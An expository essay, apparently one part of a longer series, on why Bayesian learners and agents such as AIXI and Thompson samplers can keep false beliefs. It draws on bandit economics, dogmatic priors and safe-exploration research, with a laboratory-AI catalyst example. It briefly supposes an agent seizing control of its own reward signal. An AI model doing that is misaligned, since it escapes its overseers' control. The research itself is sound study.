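In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a hypothesis space that contains every process a computer program could simulate and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. If the world follows any computable rule, that rule is in the space, and enough evidence can overcome its prior, however low. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long starts with roughly 1,000 bits against it, and at 0.77 bits of evidence per trial the learner would need about 1,300 trials to bring it to even odds.

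But no computer can run such a learner. It would have to determine which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and no program can do that in every case. Any learner that a computer can run leaves out some computable world, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose each trial of B succeeds exactly when the learner gives success a probability below one half. A program can simulate this world by running the learner and producing the opposite of its forecast. The learner never gives the actual result a probability above one half. If it had given this world any prior probability, its forecasts would have converged on the actual results, so it must have given the world zero.

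Putnam's world is artificial, but worlds that respond to a learner's beliefs are common. If catalyst B's supplier runs a copy of the laboratory AI to predict the AI's orders, and adjusts the quality of each batch based on the prediction, a true hypothesis about B must include the AI itself. AIXI, the best-known formal agent built on Solomonoff's idea, treats itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes agents that form beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. Such an agent's predictions converge if its hypothesis space contains the true universe, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

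That condition is hard to meet when several agents are trying to predict one another. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Their result shows that a learner's hypothesis space can include the learner itself without contradiction. But the agents are idealised, and an AI on real hardware still has to work with a much smaller space.

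### Letting new hypotheses in later

People don't start with every hypothesis either, but think of new ones as they go. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn have tried to build this into Bayesian theory with what they call open-minded Bayesianism, which is different from Belot's open-mindedness. In one version, the learner sets aside some probability for a catch-all, which stands for every hypothesis not yet proposed. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the learner moves part of the catch-all's prior to it, then calculates its posterior from all the past data, as if the hypothesis had been there from the start.

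Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether a Bayesian learner that can add new hypotheses must converge on the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. The learner must converge if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, because from then on it is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth in its hypothesis space. It may fail to converge if new hypotheses keep arriving forever.

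The danger comes from hypotheses made to fit the record. After 42 trials of B, somebody could propose that those results had to happen in exactly that order. This hypothesis gives the record a probability of 1, whereas the true one, that B succeeds 80% of the time, gives a typical record of that length a probability of about one in 1.3 billion. Even with a prior of one in a billion, the made-up hypothesis becomes about as probable as the true one, and its prediction for the next trial distorts the AI's forecast. It will probably fail before long, but by then someone may have proposed another. In the counterexample that Sterkenburg and de Heide construct, each new hypothesis gets a smaller prior than the one before but fits a longer record, and the forecasts never converge. The philosopher John Earman had worried about the opposite problem, that later theories would start with too little probability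 to compete.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose two rules for adding new hypotheses. First, the learner treats a new hypothesis as though it would have predicted the past data exactly as well as the learner did, so its initial posterior equals its prior. Second, the total prior available to new hypotheses stays limited. They prove that under these rules, once someone has proposed the truth, the learner's forecasts of the next result converge to the true probabilities with probability one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that its forecasts of the whole future also converge.

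This safeguard can slow learning. Suppose the AI has run 1,000 trials of B with only 30% and 50% in mind when a chemist suggests 80%. The old trials favour the new hypothesis over 50% by about 278 bits, enough to settle the matter at once, but under the rule the AI must ignore them. If the new hypothesis enters at 1%, it needs about 24 more trials to reach even odds. That is a short delay for a catalyst, but it would be a long one if each trial took a year.

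The theorem also applies only after somebody proposes the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide set aside the questions of when a learner should look for new hypotheses and how it could come up with them.

### Surprise as a signal to look further

One answer to the first of those questions is to look for a missing hypothesis when the data are too surprising. A commenter argued for this in 2026 on the forum LessWrong, under *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post about whether AI systems will stay open to correction by people. The commenter said that an AI that meets about 30 bits of evidence against its current beliefs should suspect that a hypothesis is missing, because the alternative is a one-in-a-billion coincidence. The commenter added that an AI that failed to do this would reason worse than people do, and so would probably not be very dangerous.

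The catalyst example shows how well this check can work. After 100 trials with 80 successes, the misspecified AI is almost certain that B succeeds half the time. If that were true, the chance of 80 or more successes would be about one in 1.8 billion, or almost 31 bits of surprise. An AI that ran the check would know that something was wrong, and it would easily find the hypothesis that B succeeds about 80% of the time.

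Bayes' rule does not include the check, however. It only compares the hypotheses in the space with one another, so it can assign a very high probability to the best of them even if that one fits the data terribly. To raise the probability of "something else", the AI would need to know how probable the data are under hypotheses that nobody has thought of. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that checking and revising a model fall outside Bayesian confirmation theory, although the most successful Bayesian work depends on both. Shalizi makes the same point in his blog post, using the learner that underestimates the spread of its data. A sensible statistician would compare the model's predictions with the data and see the mismatch, but the formal method does not require this comparison.

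The AI also has to decide what to count as surprising. A low probability isn't enough, because under the 50% hypothesis every exact record of 30 results, however ordinary, has a probability of about one in a billion. The AI needs to look at a summary of the data, such as the number of successes, but a poorly chosen summary can hide evidence against the hypothesis. If B succeeded in its first 50 trials and failed in the next 50, the total would match the 50% hypothesis exactly.

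With a threshold of 10 bits, the AI could have raised the alarm after only 30 trials, since 24 or more successes would have had a chance of about one in 1,400. But about one sound model in a thousand would fail such a check by luck, and each false alarm could lead the AI to add the made-up hypotheses that Sterkenburg and de Heide worry about.

Even when an alarm is justified, the learner finds out only that it needs another hypothesis, and the first one that fits may be wrong. The laboratory AI might decide that the detector is misreading a by-product, which would explain the 80% just as well. In 1859, for example, Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers searched for that planet for decades, but the right explanation came only in 1915, when Einstein completed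 a new theory of gravity. An AI might invent theories much faster than people have, but no theorem about updating guarantees that it will.

The commenter also seems too quick to conclude that an AI without this habit would pose little danger. An AI could be good at revising its ideas in chemistry, where its predictions fail often and visibly, but poor at it in fields where failures are rare or hard to notice.

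Some false models also produce no surprise. The LessWrong post compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. Once they have found and repaired the leaks, the ship will pass every test, but they still won't know whether it can survive an ocean storm. The post is about an AI's goals, but the comparison applies equally to beliefs. If the laboratory AI has tested B only in dry winter air, and none of its hypotheses includes humidity, its forecasts may be accurate all winter but fail in the humid air of July.

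## Why a learner may never run the experiment that would correct it

In January, the laboratory AI could have learned about humidity by running catalyst B in damp air, but none of its hypotheses involved humidity. A learner whose hypotheses include the right one can still fail to test it. It sees only the data its own actions produce, so to discover a mistake it must choose an action that would expose it, and it makes that choice using the mistaken belief.

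The laboratory's staff ran the 39 trials that cancelled out the AI's odds of a billion to one. Suppose instead that the AI makes every choice itself, starting from its original odds of a billion to one that B succeeds in 30% of trials rather than 80%.

### What a test costs and what it could gain

Trying B would be exploration, which means taking an action for what it will teach and not for its immediate payoff. The AI expects A to succeed in 60% of trials and B in 30%, so each trial of B costs it an expected 0.3 successes. If B turns out to be good, the AI can use it from then on and gain 0.2 successes per trial, but it thinks the chance of this is one in a billion. With N later trials at stake, a test can pay only if

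$$0.2 \times 10^{-9} \times N > 0.3,$$

which means that N must exceed 1.5 billion. A laboratory that ran a thousand trials a day would take more than 4,000 years to get through that many.

Even this figure is too low, because it assumes that one trial settles the question. The AI would need at least 22 successes in a row before it preferred B. If it keeps its losses from testing as low as it can, and drops B as soon as the results so far count against it, testing is worthwhile only if about 4.3 billion later trials depend on the result.

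So the AI keeps using A, and because runs of A supply no evidence about B, its reasons for not testing B never change. It makes no mistake in its reasoning. It estimates that the 40 or so trials of B that would typically change its mind would produce 12 fewer successes than using A, when they would actually produce 8 more.

The objection that a nearly certain learner may never recover is much stronger when the learner chooses its own experiments than when someone else supplies the data. The next table compares the number of trials that would bring the AI to even odds, if someone ran them, with the smallest number of later trials that could make a test worth running.

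| Prior probability that B is good | Trials of B needed to reach even odds | Later trials that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 26 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 39 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 in a billion billion | 78 | 1.5 billion billion |

The middle column grows with the logarithm of the odds and the last column with the odds themselves, so a prior doesn't have to be extreme to do harm. An AI with a prior of one in 10,000 and 10,000 trials ahead of it will never run a test that would probably correct it within 20 trials.

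AI systems have an advantage over a lone human chemist because they work in large numbers. If a million copies of the AI each had 5,000 trials ahead, one copy could test B and the result could benefit all 5 billion trials. This advantage depends on the copies sharing their results and on each copy valuing the others' successes as much as its own, and a prior a thousand times smaller would cancel it.

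### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists found the same problem in the 1970s when studying shops that do not know how much their customers will pay. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) compared such a seller to a gambler facing two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Each price is like one machine, and the seller learns about a price only by charging it.

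As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) describe in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. He showed that in general the seller is not. The best policy tries different prices for a while and then settles on one for good, and *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) notes that this need not be the best price. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute the failure to the opportunity cost of experiments, which is the revenue the seller gives up by trying a price it expects to be worse.

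Rothschild's result holds even without a biased prior. Suppose the laboratory AI starts at even odds that B is a good catalyst, and the future matters to it as much as 60 trials would. It should try B. But a good catalyst fails three times in a row about once in every 125 attempts, and if B's first three trials all fail, the odds fall to 43 to 1 against it. Another test would then be worthwhile only if the future mattered as much as at least 63 trials, so the AI returns to A and stays there, as it would have if it had been biased against B from the start.

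The result depends on discounting, which means counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. If each trial counts 1% less than the one before it, an endless future is worth only about 100 trials at full value. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists among the subject's "myths" the claim that the best policy always leads to incomplete learning. According to the paper, F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the Gittins index, the standard rule for such problems, leads to complete learning when rewards are not discounted. This fits the catalyst calculation, in which odds of a billion to one would still justify a test if enough trials lay ahead. But for an endless future to be worth 1.5 billion trials, the AI would have to discount each trial by less than one part in a billion.

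A seller with only a few prices to choose from might fail to learn simply because none of them is both informative and good. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) considers a seller that can charge any price in a range, and Harrison and colleagues explain how such a seller can still fail to learn. In one of their examples, the seller knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give a 50% chance at a price of 1, so the result of an offer at that price doesn't help the seller tell which formula is right.

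Suppose the seller gives the second line a probability of two thirds. The price that maximises its expected revenue from the next customer is then exactly 1. It charges 1, learns nothing, and so charges 1 again. The right price is either about 0.78 or about 1.33, and charging it would raise revenue by 7% to 9%, but the seller never finds out which it is. This happens even though the seller is far from certain of anything false.

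That seller looks only at the next sale. Harrison and colleagues show that its price can drift towards the uninformative price and stay there. McLennan had already shown that, for some pairs of straight demand lines, even the best policy for a seller that also counts later sales, at a discount, has a positive probability of ending up there.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider class of problems. They proved that, under general conditions, the learner's beliefs converge, but in some cases they don't converge to the truth even when the learner follows the best policy. So a learner's beliefs may stop changing because it has found the truth or because it no longer does anything that could change them, and an observer who sees only that the beliefs are stable can't tell which.

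Stopping early has some merit because the learner's policy gives the best average result over all the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its prior. Always testing everything would waste a lot of effort in most of those worlds. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* objects that a seller lives in only one of them and cares about its revenue there. This objection seems decisive for someone who wants to know whether an AI will end up with true beliefs, because the average is weighted by the AI's own prior, and the question is whether that prior is any good.

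Loginova and Taylor point out that people, unlike catalysts, may mislead an experimenter on purpose. A regular customer may refuse a high price he is willing to pay so that the seller will think he is poor and charge him less next time. In their two-period model, the seller's best choice is often to post prices that reveal nothing about the customer. An AI that experiments on people would have to allow for subjects who have a stake in its conclusions.

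### An ideal learner with a bad prior

All these learners consider only a few hypotheses. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It uses Solomonoff's hypothesis space, which contains every computable world. If even AIXI can fail to correct a false belief, then a hypothesis space that large and unlimited computing power do not guarantee that a learner will correct its mistakes.

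AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its predictions come from a mixture of all the environments,

$$\xi(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_{\rho} w_\rho \, \rho(e \,\|\, a),$$

where ρ(e ‖ a) is the probability that environment ρ produces the observations and rewards e in response to the actions a, and w_ρ is the prior probability of ρ, usually higher for environments with shorter programs. AIXI updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

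The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the prior depends on the choice of language, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine (an abstract computer that can run any program). This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, where a different machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, because accumulating data eventually outweigh the prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the same is not true of an agent that has to act. Their proof used what they called the dogmatic prior, under which the agent expects disaster if it ever departs from one particular policy.

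The construction starts from any policy π that a computer can carry out, however foolish. In the laboratory, π could be "always use A". Leike and Hutter then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero and stays there forever, which they call hell.

Next they choose a small number ε and form a new prior,

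$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new prior still gives every computable environment a probability above zero, as Cromwell's rule requires. If ε is 0.01, each environment's share of ξ falls by a factor of 200, or less than 8 bits.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 at every step, and the agent's probability for the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, however long it runs. The laboratory AI's odds on B stayed fixed through a thousand trials of A for the same reason.

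It remains to compare the two choices. Let V be the average future reward that ξ predicts for an agent that follows π. Since ν agrees with ξ as long as the agent conforms, the agent expects V if it conforms. If it deviates, it expects nothing from ν, and at most a reward of 1 from ξ, which has only a share of ε/(1 + ε) in its beliefs. So it conforms whenever

$$V > \varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

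With catalyst A, the AI expects a value V of about 0.6 from following π and at most 0.0099 from deviating, so it will use A forever. It can deviate only if V falls to ε or below, because then it has little to lose. If A stopped working altogether, the AI would eventually expect so little from A that it might try B.

One success with B would refute the agent's belief in the punishing environment, since ν gives no reward after a deviation. The belief survives only because the agent never tries B. Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, when guessing at random would get half.

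A fear much weaker than 99% would also keep the AI from trying B. If the AI gives the punishing environment a probability w, it can expect at most 1 − w from trying B, even if it thinks B would otherwise never fail. Since A yields 60%, any w above 40% is enough to keep it on A. If it correctly believes that B would otherwise succeed in 80% of trials, any w above 25% is enough. So an AI that is right about B's success rate, but sees a one-in-three chance that B would permanently wreck the reactor, would never use B.

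Greater patience solved the earlier problem, but it does not solve this one. With more trials ahead, the AI could gain more from B, but it would also lose more if it could never run another successful trial. Leike and Hutter identify an exception. The Bayesian policy approaches the best one if the agent considers only environments of a standard type in which it can always return to any earlier situation, and if it looks further and further ahead over time. Permanent disaster is impossible in such environments, so the agent has no reason to guard against it.

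Even under a dogmatic prior, AIXI's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value (on-policy value convergence). In the laboratory, it would therefore learn A's success rate but not what B does, and no failed prediction would prompt it to test B. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and must rely on its prior. If it then explores too little, it keeps the prior's biases.

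### When a learner chooses its data and none of its hypotheses is true

AIXI's hypotheses include the true one, but most real learners are misspecified, meaning that none of their hypotheses is true. Berk showed that a misspecified learner that only observes ends up with the hypotheses closest to the data. If the learner also acts, which hypothesis is closest can depend on its actions, because different actions produce different data.

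Suppose the AI is unsure about both catalysts and considers two rival theories. Catalyst A actually succeeds in 60% of trials and catalyst B in 80%. Each theory in the table is wrong about one catalyst.

| Pair | Theory: success rates of A and B | Catalyst the theory recommends | What the AI then sees | Theory the results favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% and 30% | A | 60% | The same one |
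| First | 40% and 80% | B | 80% | The same one |
| Second | 90% and 80% | A | 60% | Its rival |
| Second | 60% and 99% | B | 80% | Its rival |

With the first pair, the AI follows whichever theory gets ahead, and the results then support that theory. It may settle on B, or early luck may lead it to settle on A for good. With the second pair, it never settles. It uses A, finds that A does much worse than 90%, and moves towards the theory that recommends B. Then it uses B, finds that B does worse than 99%, and moves back. Each run of A shifts its beliefs towards the theory that recommends B by an average of 0.45 bits, and each run of B shifts them back by an average of 0.62 bits. These shifts balance only if it uses A, the worse catalyst, in about 58% of runs, so it will indefinitely get about 12 fewer successes per hundred runs than if it always used B.

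In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) credit the economist Yaw Nyarko with first identifying such a cycle, in 1991, in a monopolist with a mistaken model of demand. They classify what can happen with two actions and two false models. In addition to the two patterns in the table, they describe a third, in which one model is closer to the truth whichever action the learner takes. The learner then converges on that model from any starting beliefs that give both models some probability. Their learner uses Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior and so keeps trying alternatives while it is in doubt. It can still get stuck on the wrong action, because it stops trying alternatives once the evidence has removed its doubt.

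Patience helps a learner find the truth in Rothschild's problem, but it can make beliefs less stable when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack found in 2017, as Dai and colleagues report, that with such a misspecified prior a short-sighted agent's beliefs converge, while a patient agent's may not. Further experiments may only move the patient agent from one error to another.

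A learner's attempts to correct its mistakes can also make them worse. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack described in 2018 how an overconfident agent can act in ways that produce data reinforcing its false beliefs. An example from the laboratory shows how such a spiral can work. Suppose the yield of a reaction is

$$\text{yield} = \text{skill} + q - 0.8\,|s - q|,$$

where q is the quality of the raw material and s is a setting that the AI should match to q. The AI's skill is really 45, but it is sure that it is 50. The quality is 30, and the AI starts with the right setting, also 30.

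The AI expects a yield of 80 and gets 75. Since it never questions its skill, it blames the raw material, estimates the quality at about 27, and lowers the setting to match. The wrong setting reduces the yield to about 73. The AI again concludes that the material is worse than it thought, and lowers the setting to about 25. If it bases each estimate on its latest runs, this continues until it believes that the quality is 5. It then expects a yield of 55 and gets 55, so its predictions no longer fail. By this point, an error of 5 points about its own skill has led to an error of 25 points about the material and reduced the yield by 20 points.

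Underestimating its skill would do much less harm. If the AI thought its skill was 40, it would attribute the surprisingly high yields to better material and raise the setting. That would lower the yield, making it less surprising. The AI would stop at an estimate of about 32.8, less than 3 points from the truth.

Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, find the same asymmetry in how people judge one another. In their model, a school or employer holds a fixed false belief about a person's ability and learns from results how much her effort achieves. If it underrates her ability, it credits her good results to effort and assesses her more closely to encourage more of it. The closer assessment limits the error, and beliefs can settle on only one outcome. If it overrates her ability, it blames disappointing results on unproductive effort and assesses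 her less, which makes it still more pessimistic about her effort. Beliefs may then settle on any of several outcomes, and in some of them a small error about ability leads to a large one about effort.

The yield of 55 in the laboratory is an example of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In such an equilibrium, the learner acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the data from its actions as closely as any of its hypotheses can. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (2021), Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack showed that if a misspecified learner's behaviour settles down, it must settle on a *uniform* equilibrium, in which the chosen action is best under every one of the best-fitting hypotheses. They also showed that when the action is strictly best under each of them, some initial beliefs make the learner almost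 sure to end up at that equilibrium. The prior therefore affects which equilibrium the learner reaches.

Even when experience doesn't correct a false model, competition may weed out the learners that hold it. He and Libgober (2020, revised 2025) study when this happens in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*. In their setting, agents with different models play a game in pairs, and the models whose holders earn more become more common. A false model can invade a population whose model is correct. One that does so resembles an illusion of control, in which an agent thinks that only its own choices affect the outcome. The agent then behaves as though it had committed itself in advance, and a rational opponent gives way. Some false models do badly while they are rare but well once they are common, because the data their holders get from one another lead them to more profitable beliefs.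 Competition selects for payoff, and in a game against others a false model can earn more than a correct one. A laboratory AI choosing catalysts plays no such game, so a rival that had tried B would do better.

### Whether such priors are too contrived to matter

Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind their bad priors "should be considered unnatural". It would be odd to build an AI that gives 99% probability to eternal punishment for using the wrong catalyst. A prior that favours short programs includes both an environment that punishes every use of B and one that punishes every use of A, and their programs are about equally long. Their effects on the AI's choices should largely cancel, so it could act on its other beliefs.

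This is a good reason not to expect AIXI's worst failures in practice, but nobody has turned it into a guarantee. A guarantee would need a definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter report that the most notable attempt at one, by Markus Müller in 2010, failed because the calculation it depended on has no solution. Their theorem shows that a learner can rule nothing out, reason perfectly and act on its conclusions, and still never come to act well, but it does not show how often a learner will fail.

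The economic models are better evidence that the problem is common, because their assumptions are so modest. The seller who charged a price of 1 was unsure which of two reasonable demand curves was right. The AI that gave up on B after three failures began with an open mind, and the one whose settings went wrong overrated its skill by about a tenth. These are also only models, and each depends on a restriction that a sensible experimenter might lift, for instance by changing the setting at random for a few runs and noticing that the yield went up. But the learner has to see some reason to do that. The overconfident AI ends up predicting every result correctly, so checking for surprising data, which would have caught many of the errors in the last section, would not reveal its mistake.

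An AI that learns from human writing could also acquire something like a dogmatic prior without anybody designing one. If its training text contained many warnings that B destroys reactors, it might assign a one-in-three chance to that claim, which is enough to stop it from ever using B. Refusing to use B would be a mistake only if the warnings were false. Chemists don't heat sealed flasks of solvent to find out whether they explode, and an AI that refuses to do so is right, although it too will never collect the evidence that could prove it wrong.

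## Making an agent explore, and the mistakes it cannot undo

The AI gave up on catalyst B after three early failures because it estimated that another test would not be worth running. One remedy is to make an agent explore more than it would if it only maximized its expected reward. A well-known way to do this is Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, so a hypothesis with 30% probability comes up in 30% of draws. The agent acts for a while as if it were certain that hypothesis is true, updates its probabilities on the results, and draws again. It never calculates how useful a test would be, but it still explores because any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out will sometimes guide its actions.

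After those three failures, the odds against B being good were 43 to 1. With Thompson sampling and a new draw for every run, the AI would draw "B is good" about once in 44 runs, and would then test B. If B really is good, about seven more trials will typically bring the AI back to even odds, which takes about 300 runs on average. So Thompson sampling fixes this ordinary case of bad luck fairly easily.

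Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the method works far beyond slot machines and catalysts. The agent may consider any countable set of environments, such as all the computable ones, and it need not be able to return to an earlier situation or observe everything that matters. The set must include the true environment, with a prior above zero. The agent must also act on each draw long enough to cover nearly all the value of its future. If the laboratory AI counts each run 1% less than the one before, the next 459 runs hold 99% of that value, so it might redraw every 459 runs.

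Under these conditions, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, which means that in the long run the agent does as well as anyone could from its position. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where h_t is everything that has happened up to time t, V^π is the value of the agent's policy from then on in the true environment μ, and V* is the value of the best possible policy from the same point.

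The proof relies on the posterior probability of the true environment never shrinking to zero, which holds with probability one. The agent therefore keeps drawing the true environment, and each time it follows the best policy and learns what that policy yields. It also draws false hypotheses that predict better results, acts on them and finds that the predictions were wrong. Even a dogmatic prior doesn't stop this, since an agent that is 99% sure of punishment still acts on some other hypothesis in one draw out of a hundred. But the agent may learn to act well without identifying the true environment, because, as Leike and colleagues point out, its posterior generally concentrates on environments it cannot tell apart from the true one.

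### An eventual guarantee

The theorem applies to the laboratory AI with its original odds of a billion to one against B, because "B is good" has a prior above zero. But the AI draws that hypothesis only about once in a billion draws. If it redraws for every run and makes a thousand runs a day, it will take an average of about 2,700 years to test B for the first time, and one result will barely change the odds. If it keeps each draw for 459 runs, a single draw of "B is good" will settle the question, because 459 trials of B supply about 350 bits of evidence. But the average wait then grows to more than a million years, and the AI has only about two chances in a million of trying B in its first million runs.

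Leike and colleagues do not prove a rate of convergence, and they think a concrete one is probably impossible for such large classes of environments. They also show that Thompson sampling can explore too much. Suppose one slot machine pays almost the top prize every time, exactly one of a hundred others pays slightly more, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. An impatient gambler should stay with the first machine, but Thompson sampling tries about half of the hundred before it finds the best one.

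Some agents explore in other ways. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it still takes seriously, so it would test B at once if it took "B is good" seriously. A knowledge-seeking agent chooses the actions it expects to learn most from. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes BayesExp, an asymptotically optimal agent that does this in bursts. But the laboratory AI expects to learn less than a billionth of a bit from trying B, so seeking knowledge would give it little more reason to run the test than seeking payoff does.

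### When trying everything is fatal

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it could do from its current situation. If the AI has blown up the laboratory, no policy can achieve anything there, so whatever the AI does counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues give this warning about their own result, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it leads to a high reward.

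A stricter standard is regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero if the environment is recoverable. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if an agent could behave as badly as possible for a long time, then switch to the best policy and still get nearly all the value available from then on. A laboratory that can explode is not recoverable, so the result does not apply to it.

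Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Suppose, for example, that opening the reactor under pressure has a 1% chance of destroying the laboratory and the AI, and that the AI has done it five times and survived. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the highest average the AI can actually get is 0.8. Imagine a world exactly like the real one, except that from the sixth opening on, every run earns a reward of 1. A computer could simulate this world, and everything the AI has seen is consistent with it.

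If the AI never opens the reactor again, then in the imagined world it will keep getting at most 0.8 when it could have had 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world must therefore open the reactor a sixth time. It must also open it a seventh time, by the same argument with the reward moved to the seventh opening, and so on without end. Its chance of surviving a thousand openings is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

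The agent can escape this only if the dangerous action becomes unavailable. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent that can no longer do anything fatal has usually lost the power to do much else. A chemist kept away from heat, pressure and solvents would be safe, but would do very little chemistry. They prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. They also apply this result to Thompson sampling, although they class that method as optimal on average over time. Leike and colleagues had left open whether it has that property.

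The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course could stop exploring, because no untried action could offer it more. The laboratory meets the assumption, since even catalyst B fails in a fifth of its trials. Most real settings probably meet it too, because machines break and few processes succeed every time. The assumption would fail if the makers gave the agent maximal reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues note that this would basically freeze the agent's policy. It might also fail if the agent gained control of its own reward signal, which is unlikely to be safer.

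The theorem's other conditions are easier to question. It covers only agents with a guarantee for every computable world, and nobody has to build such an agent. It also does not specify when the disaster would happen. A Thompson sampler that assigned a one-in-a-billion probability to "the next opening brings perfect reward" would open the reactor about as rarely as it tried catalyst B. The long wait that makes the guarantee nearly worthless also postpones the disaster, and a general increase in exploration would make both the guarantee's benefit and the disaster arrive sooner. The AI needs some way to tell a test that may waste a run from one that may destroy the laboratory.

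An agent can't always work out by itself which actions to avoid. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't know which is which before it tries one. No method of exploring can guarantee success, because the first choice is permanent, so the agent needs knowledge from another source.

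### Caution, mentors and simulators

One answer is to make the agent assume the worst about what it hasn't tried. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that takes its most probable hypotheses until together they cover a fraction β of its posterior, such as 95%. If M_β is that set, the agent follows the policy

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in M_{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

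which does best in the worst case that the set allows. It may also hand a decision to a mentor, such as an experienced chemist.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if its designers don't know how to describe the event. The result covers any event that a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise. Let w be the agent's prior for the hypothesis that the world is as it really is, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. The chance that the event first happens because of an action chosen by the agent, rather than by the mentor, is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million and the designers want to guarantee that this chance is below 1%, they must set β above 99.999999%.

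The hypothesis in this proof has the same form as the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior. Cohen and Hutter use it to keep the agent safe, but it also prevents the agent from learning. The laboratory AI's set M_β always includes "B is poor", so the pessimistic AI chooses A whatever the value of β, and will learn about B only if somebody else tries it.

A mentor can help. Suppose a chemist runs the laboratory first and uses each catalyst half the time. After about 78 runs, 39 of them with B, the AI typically reaches even odds and will soon prefer B, so it ends up outperforming the chemist. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor while its requests for help die away, and give an example in which it outperforms a mentor who chooses by flipping a coin. But if the chemist has read the same mistaken report and never uses B, the AI learns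 nothing about B from watching him.

Their agent also may not ask at the right moment. It asks when, under a hypothesis drawn from its posterior, the mentor would do clearly better, so an AI that is a billion to one sure about B will almost never ask for that reason. The computation is also far from feasible unless the set of hypotheses is very simple.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's own agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. It can also learn about the mentor's habits, so it has a reason to watch a chemist at work even when it is confident about the catalysts. They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed over about 7%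 of its steps, and on average it scored higher than the mentor, Thompson sampling and two other exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. This shows only that Mentee's exploration is safe. It could still destroy itself while following a plan it wrongly believed was good.

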